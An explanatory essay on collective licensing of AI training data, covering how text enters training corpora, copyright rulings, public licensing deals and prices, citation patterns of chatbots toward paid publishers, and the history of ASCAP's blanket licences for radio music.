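# Collective licensing of AI training data and whose voices shape the models

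## How does text get into a training corpus, and what does a licence change?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text, and through that to answer questions, write and translate. Its training corpus is the text it learns from, an enormous amount of writing that people produced for other purposes. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta built their early corpora largely by copying the public web without asking the people who wrote it. They now also buy permission, both from single large owners such as news groups and from organisations that license the works of many owners together. The second arrangement is called collective licensing, and composers and music publishers have used it for more than a century.

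Most of the argument over these licences concerns payment, but they also influence whose writing the models are trained on. Very large numbers of people now use a handful of models to answer their questions, and a language, region or school of thought with little text in the corpus may have little presence in the answers. Whether licences increase or reduce that presence depends on how text gets from its author to the model, and on which of those steps a licence affects.

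### From web page to model

Collecting an article from a regional newspaper's website starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages, saves a copy of each and follows the links to more. Many corpora start from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives its archives away. A typical release holds a few billion pages, far less than the whole web, so Common Crawl ranks domains by how closely other sites link to them and takes more pages from those near the top. A newspaper that few sites link to is therefore at a disadvantage before any AI company has made a decision. The large AI companies also run their own crawlers.

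The newspaper can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a plain text file in which a site's operator lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Two lines are enough to tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay off an entire site. But Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a legal analysis of the European options, points out that compliance is voluntary, that many crawlers seem to ignore such files, and that a block can also catch legitimate uses such as search indexing. The file is also controlled by the site's operator, who may not be the article's author, and it doesn't affect copies of the article on other sites or in old Common Crawl archives.

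Books and closed archives enter a training corpus in other ways. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, and later bought print books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. An owner who signs a licence can supply clean files with dates and bylines, including material that was never on the open web.

Developers then filter the text, because raw crawl data is full of menus, cookie notices and spam. Leading companies now say little about how they do this, but Google's C4 corpus, which the company built from one month of Common Crawl in 2019, gives an idea of the rules. Google kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages unless a language detector rated them as English with at least 99% confidence, and removed any page with a word from a public list of obscene terms. These rules are reasonable, but they remove some writers' work more than others'. The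 obscenity list, for example, excludes sex education and some gay and lesbian writing along with pornography. Other pipelines add a classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good.

Developers then remove duplicates, so a news agency story that 300 sites carried may be reduced to a single copy. An owner may therefore deliver far more text than ends up in the corpus. Removing duplicates saves computation and makes the model less likely to memorise passages word for word, though according to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, neither this step nor filtering fully eliminates that risk.

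The developer then decides how heavily to draw on each source, and pretraining begins. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely next time. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of example answers, and ratings of the model's own answers, to shape how it behaves. The newspaper article may also be used later through retrieval, when a chatbot looks up the page because a user has asked about its subject. This can happen even if the model never trained on the article.

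### Admission and influence

The weighting step has a simple formula. If source *i* contributes n_i tokens and the developer gives it a sampling weight of w_i, its share of training is

p_i = w_i n_i / Σ_j w_j n_j

where the sum runs over every source in the corpus. At weight 1 the developer draws on a source in proportion to its size. At weight 10 the model goes through that source ten times for each pass through a source of weight 1.

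Suppose a publisher licenses an archive of 5 billion tokens, roughly 38,000 books of 100,000 words each. It becomes part of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size that Meta reported for its Llama 3 models in 2024. If all the text has weight 1, the archive supplies about 0.03% of the tokens. If the archive's weight rises to 10 and the rest stays at 1, it counts as 50 billion tokens in an effective total of 15,045 billion, or about 0.33%. It would need a weight of about 30 to reach 1%. At weight 0, the archive is not used in training, even though the AI company has paid for it.

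A licence therefore determines whether a text is admitted to the corpus, but the developer still decides how much influence it has unless the contract specifies it. Even a contract that fixed w_i at 10 would not fix the share, because the denominator includes the other weights. If every owner negotiated a weight of 10, every share would be the same as if all the weights were 1.

Developers do sample some sources more or less heavily than their size would imply. In the training mix that OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020, Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of those sampled during training. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 82% of the available tokens but 60% of those sampled.

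A source's share of the corpus is only a rough guide to its influence, though. An archive that supplies 0.03% of all tokens may supply nearly all the training text about one county's politics, so its small overall share hardly matters on that subject. Heavy repetition also has drawbacks, because the model learns less from each extra pass over the same text than it would from new text, and it becomes more likely to memorise passages, which has mattered in court.

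### When the law requires a licence

Copyright gives owners control over copying, and every route into a corpus involves copying, so a developer needs permission unless an exception applies. Whether one applies depends on the country and on which act a court is examining. Collecting text, training on it, storing it in recoverable form inside a model and reproducing it in an answer can each raise a separate claim.

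In the United States the main exception is fair use. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, list the four factors that judges weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test, within days of each other, to the training of language models on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge held that training was fair use but that keeping a central library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to their market, but added that in many circumstances training without permission would be illegal. According to EconoTimes, in *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026),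 each decision depended on the record before the judge.

In the first appeals court ruling, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a win for Thomson Reuters over Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had trained a legal search engine on summaries from the Westlaw database, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). It is unclear how far the ruling reaches. Ross's system generated no text, the summaries involved little creativity, and the product competed directly with Westlaw. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) had listed these differences before the hearing. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

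*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) read the decision much more broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever a market in training licences exists or is emerging. That probably overstates the decision, but there is a real disagreement over whether lost training fees count as market harm. The two California judges had refused to count them, since a fee is only "lost" if the developer owed it. If higher courts do count them, every licence that one company signs will weaken the fair use defence of companies that train without a licence. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) noted that the question was still unsettled in US courts on 5 November 2026.

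The European Union has a written exception instead. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. They must have lawful access, and the owner must not have opted out by reserving the right in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. Owners cannot opt out of a separate version of the exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Robots.txt is a common way to opt out, but there is no standard format, and courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have reached different conclusions about what counts. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the deeper problem is that owners can only exclude their work or let it be used without pay.

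Lawyers also dispute whether training a generative model counts as mining. Stober and Dornis argue that it does not, because mining extracts knowledge from a collection, while generative training aims at new material that resembles the collection. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took the other side on 3 November 2026, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), training is as a rule free under the exception. This is limited support, because Szpunar thought the training questions inadmissible, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He also warned in the opinion, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), that some views on such hypothetical matters were provisional. The opinion does not bind the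 judges, who have yet to rule.

Szpunar was stricter on retrieval. A chatbot may relate the facts in an article it has fetched, but its provider may infringe the publisher's right if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Getting round a paywall to fetch the article also counts against the provider. A publisher could therefore have a stronger claim to payment for retrieval than for training. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can.

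Courts disagree most sharply about memorisation. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the court found infringement both in the model and in its outputs. OpenAI appealed that December, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026 the lower court ruled for GEMA again, in a case against the music generator Suno, and held that the mining exception does not cover works a model has memorised.

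Suno trained its model in the United States, but a German court took jurisdiction over that training. It did so under a rule that only collecting societies can invoke, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. A songwriter suing alone could not have used that rule, so authors have a reason to join a society besides the licences it sells.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in November 2025, the High Court in London held that an image model that stores no copies of the pictures is not an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the Munich judges in the Suno case directly contradicted this ruling. British copyright law exempts text and data mining only for non-commercial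 research, so a company that trains a model in Britain probably needs permission, while one that trains abroad and offers the model in Britain may not.

While the law is unsettled, a licence is partly insurance against legal claims. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) say in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* that licensing deals reduce developers' legal risk and give them lawful access to more reliable text. A ruling that training needs no licence would remove much of the legal benefit but leave the benefit of access, which is worth most to owners whose text can't be crawled.

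### The kinds of licence

Five arrangements come up throughout the debate.

- A bilateral licence is a deal between one owner of text and one AI company.
- A voluntary collective licence comes from a collecting society, an organisation that licenses the works of many rightsholders together, and covers only those who have given it a mandate, meaning the authority to license that particular use.
- An extended collective licence also covers rightsholders who never joined the society, because the law says so, usually with a right to opt out.
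- A statutory licence is permission that the law itself gives in return for a set payment, so that the owner cannot refuse.
- A levy is a charge on AI companies that goes into a fund for creators and has no tie to particular works.

The owner has less power to refuse further down this list. The first two options require the owner's agreement. An extended licence allows use unless the owner objects, and a statutory licence allows it even if the owner objects. Advocate General Szpunar addressed a related question on 19 November 2026, in a case about Belgian rules for online platforms. In his view, EU law does not in principle stop a country from separating the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it, but press publishers must remain able to refuse (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*,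 2026). A statutory licence for news text would be hard to reconcile with that reasoning.

In the share formula, the four licences can change n_i, the text a developer may lawfully use. A levy can move money without changing n_i or the corpus. Neither the licences nor the levy sets w_i unless someone writes that into the terms.

### Three meanings of "representative"

People who want a representative corpus may want different things. Some may want it to have the same mix as everything people have written, or at least everything available. Others may want each group's share of the corpus to match its share of the population. Still others may want enough text from every small group for the model to handle its language or answer questions about its affairs, whatever the proportions in the rest of the corpus.

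In an invented country with three language groups, a group's share of the population can differ widely from its share of the available text. Group A is 80% of the population and has written 97% of the text, group B is 19.9% and has written 2.98%, and group C is 0.1% and has written 0.02%. The available text totals a trillion tokens. A developer wants to train on a trillion tokens, and somebody has proposed a minimum of 5 billion for each group.

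| Mix of the corpus | A (billion tokens) | B (billion tokens) | C (billion tokens) | Existing text | Population | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 970 | 29.8 | 0.2 | met | missed | missed |
| By population | 800 | 199 | 1 | missed | met | missed |
| With a floor | 965.2 | 29.8 | 5 | missed | missed | met |

The population mix greatly increases B's share of the text but leaves C below the floor, because C is a tiny part of the population that the corpus mirrors. The floor raises C's share but doesn't help B, which has a fifth of the population and 3% of the text. A developer could correctly call any of these corpora representative in one sense.

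The word "population" has to be defined, since it could mean a country's citizens, the speakers of a language or the users of the product. "Existing text" also requires a choice, because the web, library collections and everything companies have offered for sale are different mixtures of text.

Sampling weights alone can produce all three mixes, but only by repeating text. To give C its 5 billion tokens, the developer must train the model on the same 200 million tokens 25 times, and the repeats add no new information about C. More text from C has to come from archives that nobody has scanned, publishers who have not sold their text, or people who have not yet written anything down. A licence could help with the first two, if someone has a reason to offer one to a group that small.

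## Who has sold text to AI companies, and what did the deals buy?

Most of the known sellers are large, and more of them publish news than anything else. AI companies don't have to announce licences, so some sellers may be unknown. Public counts, drawn from press releases, company filings and news reports, range from 52 deals to 274, largely because their compilers count different things.

### Counting the deals

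Rob Kelly, who runs a newsletter on AI licensing, has tracked announced and reported deals since January 2023. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) lists 91 deals across all media as of June 2026, including 48 for news, 16 for music and audio, and 12 for images and video. OpenAI signed 24, almost twice as many as either Microsoft or Meta.

Other lists are shorter. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public deals, including 26 in news, 15 in academic publishing and 14 for user-generated content such as forum posts. *Feeding the machines* (Gebert, 2025) lists 52 deals up to May 2025, excluding China, and 40 of those were with news and magazine publishers. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, is the biggest buyer on Gebert's list, with 37% of the deals, but has only three deals on the other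 list. This is probably because Perplexity signs up publishers through a standard programme, which may be counted as many deals or as one.

The figure of 274 comes from a report that the consultancy WPI Economics wrote for the BPI, the trade body for British record labels. Music Week's *BPI report* describes the 274 as commercial agreements between AI developers and rightsholders in a range of creative sectors. Most involve generative systems trained on copyrighted works, but some concern technology for identifying content or managing rights, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Counts 274 AI Licensing Deals Across Creative Industries*. So the number doesn't show how many licences for text exist. The BPI also has an interest in a high count, because it uses the research in *UK music industry on the cusp of AI licensing boom* (2026) to argue that the British government should leave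 copyright law as it is, and a busy licensing market supports that argument.

None of these lists can include private deals. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 of them for every public one. That would mean roughly 4,500 to 9,000 private deals, but the ratio is one negotiator's guess. The public record is also patchy. Kelly says that Anthropic has never disclosed a deal, while *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) names Anthropic as a buyer of scientific text from the publisher Wiley.

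Gebert found only five languages among the 52 deals: English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) has since reported a deal in Portuguese, a commercial agreement that the Brazilian newspaper Folha signed with OpenAI to settle its lawsuit against the company. The closest thing to a breakdown by country is OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), which matches 91 deals with news publishers (a different 91 from Kelly's) to 314 websites. English-language publications received 88.7% of the citations that AI search tools gave those sites in June 2026, and North American publications received 73.0%. These are shares of citations, so they would overstate the English share of the deals if the tools prefer English pages.

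Small sellers have made few of these deals. The BPI's researchers surveyed 31 independent music companies and found that 25% of the medium-sized firms had completed an AI deal, compared with 5% of the smaller ones. With so few respondents, that 5% must be a single company. In journalism, Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English as effectively absent from the market.

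### What the buyers paid

Prices are even harder to find than deals. Of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues found, 57 have no public price, and the other 16 add up to about $677 million. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found public values for only two of their 91 deals. The table gives the best-known prices for text.

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | What the buyer gets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
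| News Corp, OpenAI | over $250 million across five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | news archive and other articles | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| News Corp, Meta | up to $50 million a year | articles for Meta's AI products | Tobitt |
| Reddit, Google | about $60 million a year | a continuing feed of users' posts | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| New York Times, Amazon | $20–25 million a year | articles for Alexa's summaries and for training | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
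| Dotdash Meredith, OpenAI | at least $16 million a year | magazine and website archives | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| Taylor & Francis, Microsoft | about $10 million | academic journals and textbooks | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | $5,000 a title | non-fiction books for training | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |

The HarperCollins deal, which splits the money equally between author and publisher, is the only one of these deals with a price per work. A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so Microsoft paid nearly 4 cents a token. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 would have cost well over $500 billion. A developer can pay that rate for a few thousand chosen books but not for a whole corpus. Anthropic's settlement with authors came to about $3,000 a book, but that was compensation for piracy, so it is weak evidence of the market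 price of permission.

Gebert thinks that volume, expertise and freshness drive prices. That would explain why Reddit, with its constant new posts, earns much more than Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa, which OpenAI reportedly offered between $1 million and $5 million. Too few prices are public to test the idea, and those probably skew high because listed companies report the sums that matter to investors. Even for a big seller, AI income can be a small share of revenue. Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’* reports that Wiley earned $49 million from AI in its 2026 financial year, and that sum was about 3% of its revenue.

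### Why the sellers are large

A contract takes about the same amount of work whether it covers one book or 50,000. Suppose each contract costs $2,000 in lawyers' and managers' time. If one publisher controls all 38,000 books a developer wants, even a very elaborate contract would cost little per book. Negotiating with 38,000 authors separately would cost $76 million before any licensing fees.

Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, argues in the online publication ProMarket that training data is valuable in aggregate, but that any one book or post adds approximately nothing. OpenAI could value Condé Nast's magazines as a collection, but would have struggled to value one article. For most individual writers, then, making a deal costs more than the deal could be worth to the buyer. Collective schemes and online marketplaces try to solve this problem by spreading the cost over many owners.

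Gebert points out that news publishers usually own the rights in what they print, so an AI company needs only the publisher's agreement. In academic publishing, researchers, universities and publishers may each hold some of the rights. News text is also convenient to use because it is edited, carries a date and covers many subjects.

### Paying for access

Sag disputes that these deals prove AI companies can license what they train on, and that being able to license it would mean the law should make them do so. The first objection is that many of the deals may not be about copyright. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts and give the site a non-exclusive licence, so Reddit can't sue an AI company for infringing it. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit anyway. Sag concludes that they are mainly buying access, because a supported data feed doesn't break when a website changes its layout,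 and an approved user runs less risk of a claim for breach of the site's terms. Sag sees OpenAI's contracts with News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer similarly, as payment for text behind paywalls and for permission to show summaries in ChatGPT.

Sag accepts that some deals include permission to train, and the HarperCollins contract plainly does. But a fee for a data feed is weak evidence that a market in training permission exists, and that matters in the American dispute over lost training fees.

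Sag's other objection is about scale. Sag and Peter Yu, another legal scholar, estimated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training corpus. That rate is about 47 million tokens a year, or around 100,000 words a day. Even if the paper had written that much every year since its founding in 1851, its archive would hold about 8 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the corpus. Sag adds that a corpus of such text would lack the diversity a general model needs. If developers could use only what large owners sell, they would have far too little text, most of it from a narrow set of institutions.

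This argument against replacing the open web with bilateral licences is hard to rebut, but it doesn't show that licensed text is unimportant. Sag allows that the Times may be so good and distinctive that it is worth paying for. Volume is a poor measure of what scarce or carefully edited text contributes. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that developers pay premium prices for small, high-quality datasets in post-training, whereas pretraining depends on bulk. Chegg, a homework-help company, earned about $11 million in the first half of 2025 from licensing question-and-answer pairs written by experts. The Brookings commentary argues that journalism also gives models factual grounding and up-to-date information, which publishers overlook when they price their work by the web traffic they have lost. It favours publishers' interests and doesn't measure this contribution, but buyers seem to agree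 at least partly, given the prices they pay.

The scarcity argument is much stronger for a local archive with no substitute than for national news in English, where dozens of outlets report the same events. Yet most of the known money has gone to national news.

### From training rights to live access

Text can also be valuable because it is new. As ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) points out, data can lose value quickly as the world changes. To answer questions about this morning's news, a model has to retrieve recent articles, and their owners can charge for that separately from training.

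Early contracts often combined the two uses. Under its December 2023 deal with OpenAI, Axel Springer was to supply both text for training and current articles that ChatGPT could draw on in its answers, Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Later deals lean towards the second use. The Guardian's agreement with OpenAI, for instance, lets ChatGPT show short summaries and extracts with credit to the paper, according to Press Gazette.

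The deal lists both show licensing moving towards retrieval, but they differ on the timing. By Gebert's count, 40 of the 52 deals up to May 2025 covered retrieval and 16 covered training, with four covering both. Kelly's list has two deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Kelly projects 34 such deals out of 36 for 2026 by extrapolating from the first part of the year. Licensing for retrieval is also a meaningful and growing part of the market for book and journal publishers, according to the British trade report summarised in UKSG's *Content Superpower* (2026).

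Traffic on publishers' websites shows the same trend. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, found that visits by training crawlers fell about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. Visits by bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question rose about 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

A developer can train on an archive once and keep the benefit, but it needs live access to get new articles as they appear, so publishers can charge again. Some contracts, such as Amazon's with Reach, the owner of the Mirror and the Express, tie payment to use. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expects live access to widen the market, because companies that rely on retrieval may need licences from all news sources, not only famous ones (quoted in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism*).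 That could help small publishers, though the deal lists show little sign of it so far. Brookings' commentary objects to treating training and retrieval as separate markets. It argues that retrieval would be useless without a model that can read and write, and that publishers weren't paid for the text that helped build that model.

The two kinds of licence affect chatbot readers differently. A contract for retrieval alone adds no tokens to the training corpus, so the publisher's share of the corpus doesn't change, but the contract may change which articles the chatbot consults today.

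### Do chatbots favour the publishers they pay?

There was early reason to suspect that the deals bought publishers better placement in ChatGPT. A 2023 news report, *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, quoted an unnamed source saying that Axel Springer's articles would get a "favorable position" in ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in late 2024, a request for the day's news brought up the New York Post, Reuters and Vogue, and Poynter (2024) noted that the Post and Vogue belonged to OpenAI's partners.

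OtterlyAI and PressRanger ran the largest study of how deals affect citations, matching 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with the 91 news deals. ChatGPT cited the average page from an OpenAI partner 10.2 times, 48% more than the 6.9 times for a page from a publisher without any deal. Google's partners had no such advantage on Google's AI products, nor did Perplexity's partners on Perplexity.

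OpenAI chose well-known publishers, mostly in English, and chatbots might cite them often even without a contract. Microsoft's Copilot cites partners of OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Perplexity 61% to 85% more per page than unlicensed publishers, although those contracts are with other companies. The study attributes this to the publishers' size.

A fairer test is to compare citation rates for publishers that signed only with OpenAI. ChatGPT cited their pages 112% more often than those of unlicensed publishers, while the other platforms cited them 45% more often. If the 45% reflects how prominent these publishers would be anyway, the deal might account for the rest of ChatGPT's difference, about 46% more citations than their prominence predicts (2.12 / 1.45 = 1.46). This assumes that, without the deals, ChatGPT would cite prominent publishers at the same relative rate as the other platforms, which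 nobody outside OpenAI can check.

Two other features of the comparison could distort it. The averages include only pages that received at least one citation, so pages that no chatbot cited don't lower their publisher's average. Some publishers without deals have also refused AI companies access to their work. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an academic audit, found that xAI's Grok 4 attributed its answers to BBC articles 28.5% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 0.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The audit links this at least partly to the BBC's blocking of crawlers and its legal threats. Some of the gap between partners and other publishers may therefore come from such refusals rather than from preferential treatment of partners.

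PressRanger and OtterlyAI, which ran the study, also have a commercial interest in its findings. Abu-Fadel (2026) noted in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* that PressRanger distributes press releases and OtterlyAI sells tools for monitoring AI search, so both gain if companies believe they can win citations by choosing the right outlets. The firms say they repeated the ChatGPT comparison with unlicensed publishers of similar citation volume, but Abu-Fadel found no published account of how they selected those publishers. The firms concede that their findings show association, not causation.

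*Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, by BuzzStream, another company that serves the public relations industry, draws a more sceptical conclusion from similar data. OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but they also ran seven of the ten most-cited news sites in the whole dataset, which also covered Google's tools. The Associated Press, which had agreed to supply Google's Gemini with a live news feed, didn't appear in Gemini's answers.

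Research on German news gives better evidence because researchers can follow one large partner, Axel Springer, across systems. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared more than 24,000 answers collected over five weeks from ChatGPT's website and its API, the interface software developers use to connect to the model. Axel Springer's welt.de and bild.de made up about 13% of all references on the website but only 2% in the API, according to The Decoder. Welt.de was the most-cited source on the website and ranked 61st in the API.

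A publisher's fame can't explain that gap by itself, since the publisher is the same in both cases. But the website also cited public broadcasters far more often than the API did (34.6% of sources against 12.2%), so it may simply use a search system that ranks well-known outlets higher. The researchers found no clear or consistent pattern in how ChatGPT used traditional news outlets overall.

The German think tank Agora compared five AI systems by asking them for the latest news on subjects such as migration and climate. Fink & Fuchs' *The new gatekeepers*, a public relations agency's summary of the study, reports that ChatGPT cited Welt more often than the other nine sources in its top ten combined. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini each cited a public broadcaster most. Agora suggests that OpenAI's partnership with Axel Springer, Welt's publisher, may be one reason ChatGPT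 cited Welt so often.

British results are more ambiguous. In *Revealed*, an audit by the think tank IPPR, The Guardian, an OpenAI partner, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers to news questions. It also appeared in 53% of Gemini's answers and was Gemini's most common source, so the OpenAI contract alone can't explain its prominence.

OpenAI probably favours Axel Springer on ChatGPT's website, at least for news in German. Both German comparisons support this, and OpenAI reportedly promised the publisher good placement. The broader claim that a deal buys citations looks weak, given the results for Google and Perplexity.

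Licences poorly explain why chatbots rely so heavily on a few outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the 20 most-cited news sources received 67.3% of news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Perplexity has signed many deals, yet its citations were the most widely spread. IPPR found that a single news brand received, on average, 34% of each tool's journalistic citations, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. The favoured brand differs between tools. The media scholar Nielsen (2026) similarly writes in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms* that AI tools send visits to fewer publishers than search engines or social media do.

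More citations may also do little for journalism. In the OtterlyAI and PressRanger data, 58.8% of the citations to licensed publishers went to lists of best products, buying guides and reviews, and only 5.1% to dated news articles. Citations often bring no readers. Publishers with deals used to get noticeably more clicks per citation, but Brookings' commentary reports that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, as click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. A deal doesn't guarantee correct credit either. In 2024 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT to identify quotations from 20 publishers, some with OpenAI deals and some without. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content* concluded that all of them risked misattribution.

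Sometimes the obstacle is finding the text, not getting permission to use it. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) describes a test with an investigation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV into industrial use of groundwater, which anyone could read online for free. The researchers asked three chatbots how long one plant's water permit ran and how much water it allowed. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't find the figures, and Gemini 3 gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly when given the article's web address. This was only one question about one article, but a licence would not have helped CORRECTIV here unless it also made the chatbots more likely to find the page.

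## Did music rights societies change which music was heard?

Bilateral deals leave out most small owners, because a contract costs more than one writer's work is worth to the buyer. Songwriters had the same problem before the First World War and dealt with it by selling permission together. The nearest thing to a test of how collective licensing affects the works people encounter took place in the United States. For ten months in 1941, the largest society's songs almost vanished from network radio, and a new society with different members filled part of the gap.

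### A right that was hard to enforce

American law had given composers control over public performances of their music since 1897, and a 1909 act limited that control to performances for profit. Few composers collected anything, because a songwriter in New York couldn't monitor every hotel orchestra in the country, and a hotel that wanted to obey the law would have had to trace the owner of each tune. French composers had solved this in 1851 by founding a society to license their music jointly. In 1914 the operetta composer Victor Herbert and eight others founded an American equivalent, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP). *The ASCAP Biographical Dictionary of Composers, Authors, and Publishers*, the society's own directory of members, gives its initial membership as about 170 writers and 22 publishers (McNamara, 1948).

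Restaurants argued that their music wasn't performed "for profit" because they charged only for food. Two such cases reached the Supreme Court together. The Vanderbilt Hotel's orchestra had played a march during meals, and Shanley's, a restaurant on Broadway, had hired singers to perform the title song of a comic opera, *Sweethearts*. A federal appeals court had sided with both businesses, but Justice Holmes (1917) reversed both decisions in *Herbert v. Shanley Co*. He reasoned that diners paid for the whole evening, even though the bill mentioned only the food, and that a restaurant that hired musicians did so to make money, whether or not it succeeded.

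After that ruling, restaurants, dance halls and later radio stations could no longer avoid paying for music by letting people hear it free. The court did not decide what permission should cost or who should sell it. For the next two decades, ASCAP had little competition in selling permission or setting its price.

### One fee for the whole repertoire

ASCAP mainly sold blanket licences. A radio station paid one fee and could broadcast any song in ASCAP's repertoire as often as it liked. By the late 1930s the usual fee was 5% of the station's advertising revenue, including revenue from news programmes. A station with $100,000 a year in advertising revenue owed $5,000, whether it played one ASCAP song or 50,000.

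Once a station had paid, playing another ASCAP song cost it nothing more, whether the song was by an obscure member or Irving Berlin. A copyrighted song from outside the repertoire needed a separate payment on top of the $5,000. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) complained in its pamphlet *Portrait of a "Protector"* (1940) that stations that had paid for all of ASCAP's music could afford little else, so nearly every popular song on the air was ASCAP's. The NAB was fighting over fees and had reason to exaggerate, but its economic reasoning is sound. Carnegie Hall's *Timeline of African American Music* also describes virtually all the music on early radio as either ASCAP's or out of copyright.

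Some stations had a different contract, which charged them only for programmes that used ASCAP songs. Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), a trade magazine that sided with the broadcasters, reported that ASCAP had collected evidence that a few of these stations kept its music out of certain programmes to save money.

### Who could join ASCAP?

A blanket licence favours members over outsiders, so admission to ASCAP mattered. According to the NAB, a songwriter needed five successfully published songs and then the approval of ASCAP's directors, who elected one another. New members usually spent a year on probation without royalties. In 1939 ASCAP had about 1,100 writers.

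Publication generally meant sheet music. The requirement suited Broadway composers and the New York song publishers known as Tin Pan Alley, who sold songs in print. Many blues and country musicians found it much harder to meet, because their songs often went straight onto records or passed from one performer to another without anyone writing them down.

ASCAP did not exclude Black songwriters as a group, although popular histories often say that it excluded Black and country songwriters. Harry T. Burleigh and James Weldon Johnson, who were both Black, belonged from the beginning, and W. C. Handy belonged from the 1920s. The Library of Congress's *ASCAP* lists Handy's "Beale Street Blues" among the members' compositions. The New York Public Library's files on ASCAP members also include Eubie Blake, the Black ragtime pianist and Broadway composer. When ASCAP gave two free concerts in San Francisco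 in 1940 to win public support against the broadcasters, TIME reported that Handy played "St. Louis Blues" on the cornet and the Black composer William Grant Still conducted one of his own works.

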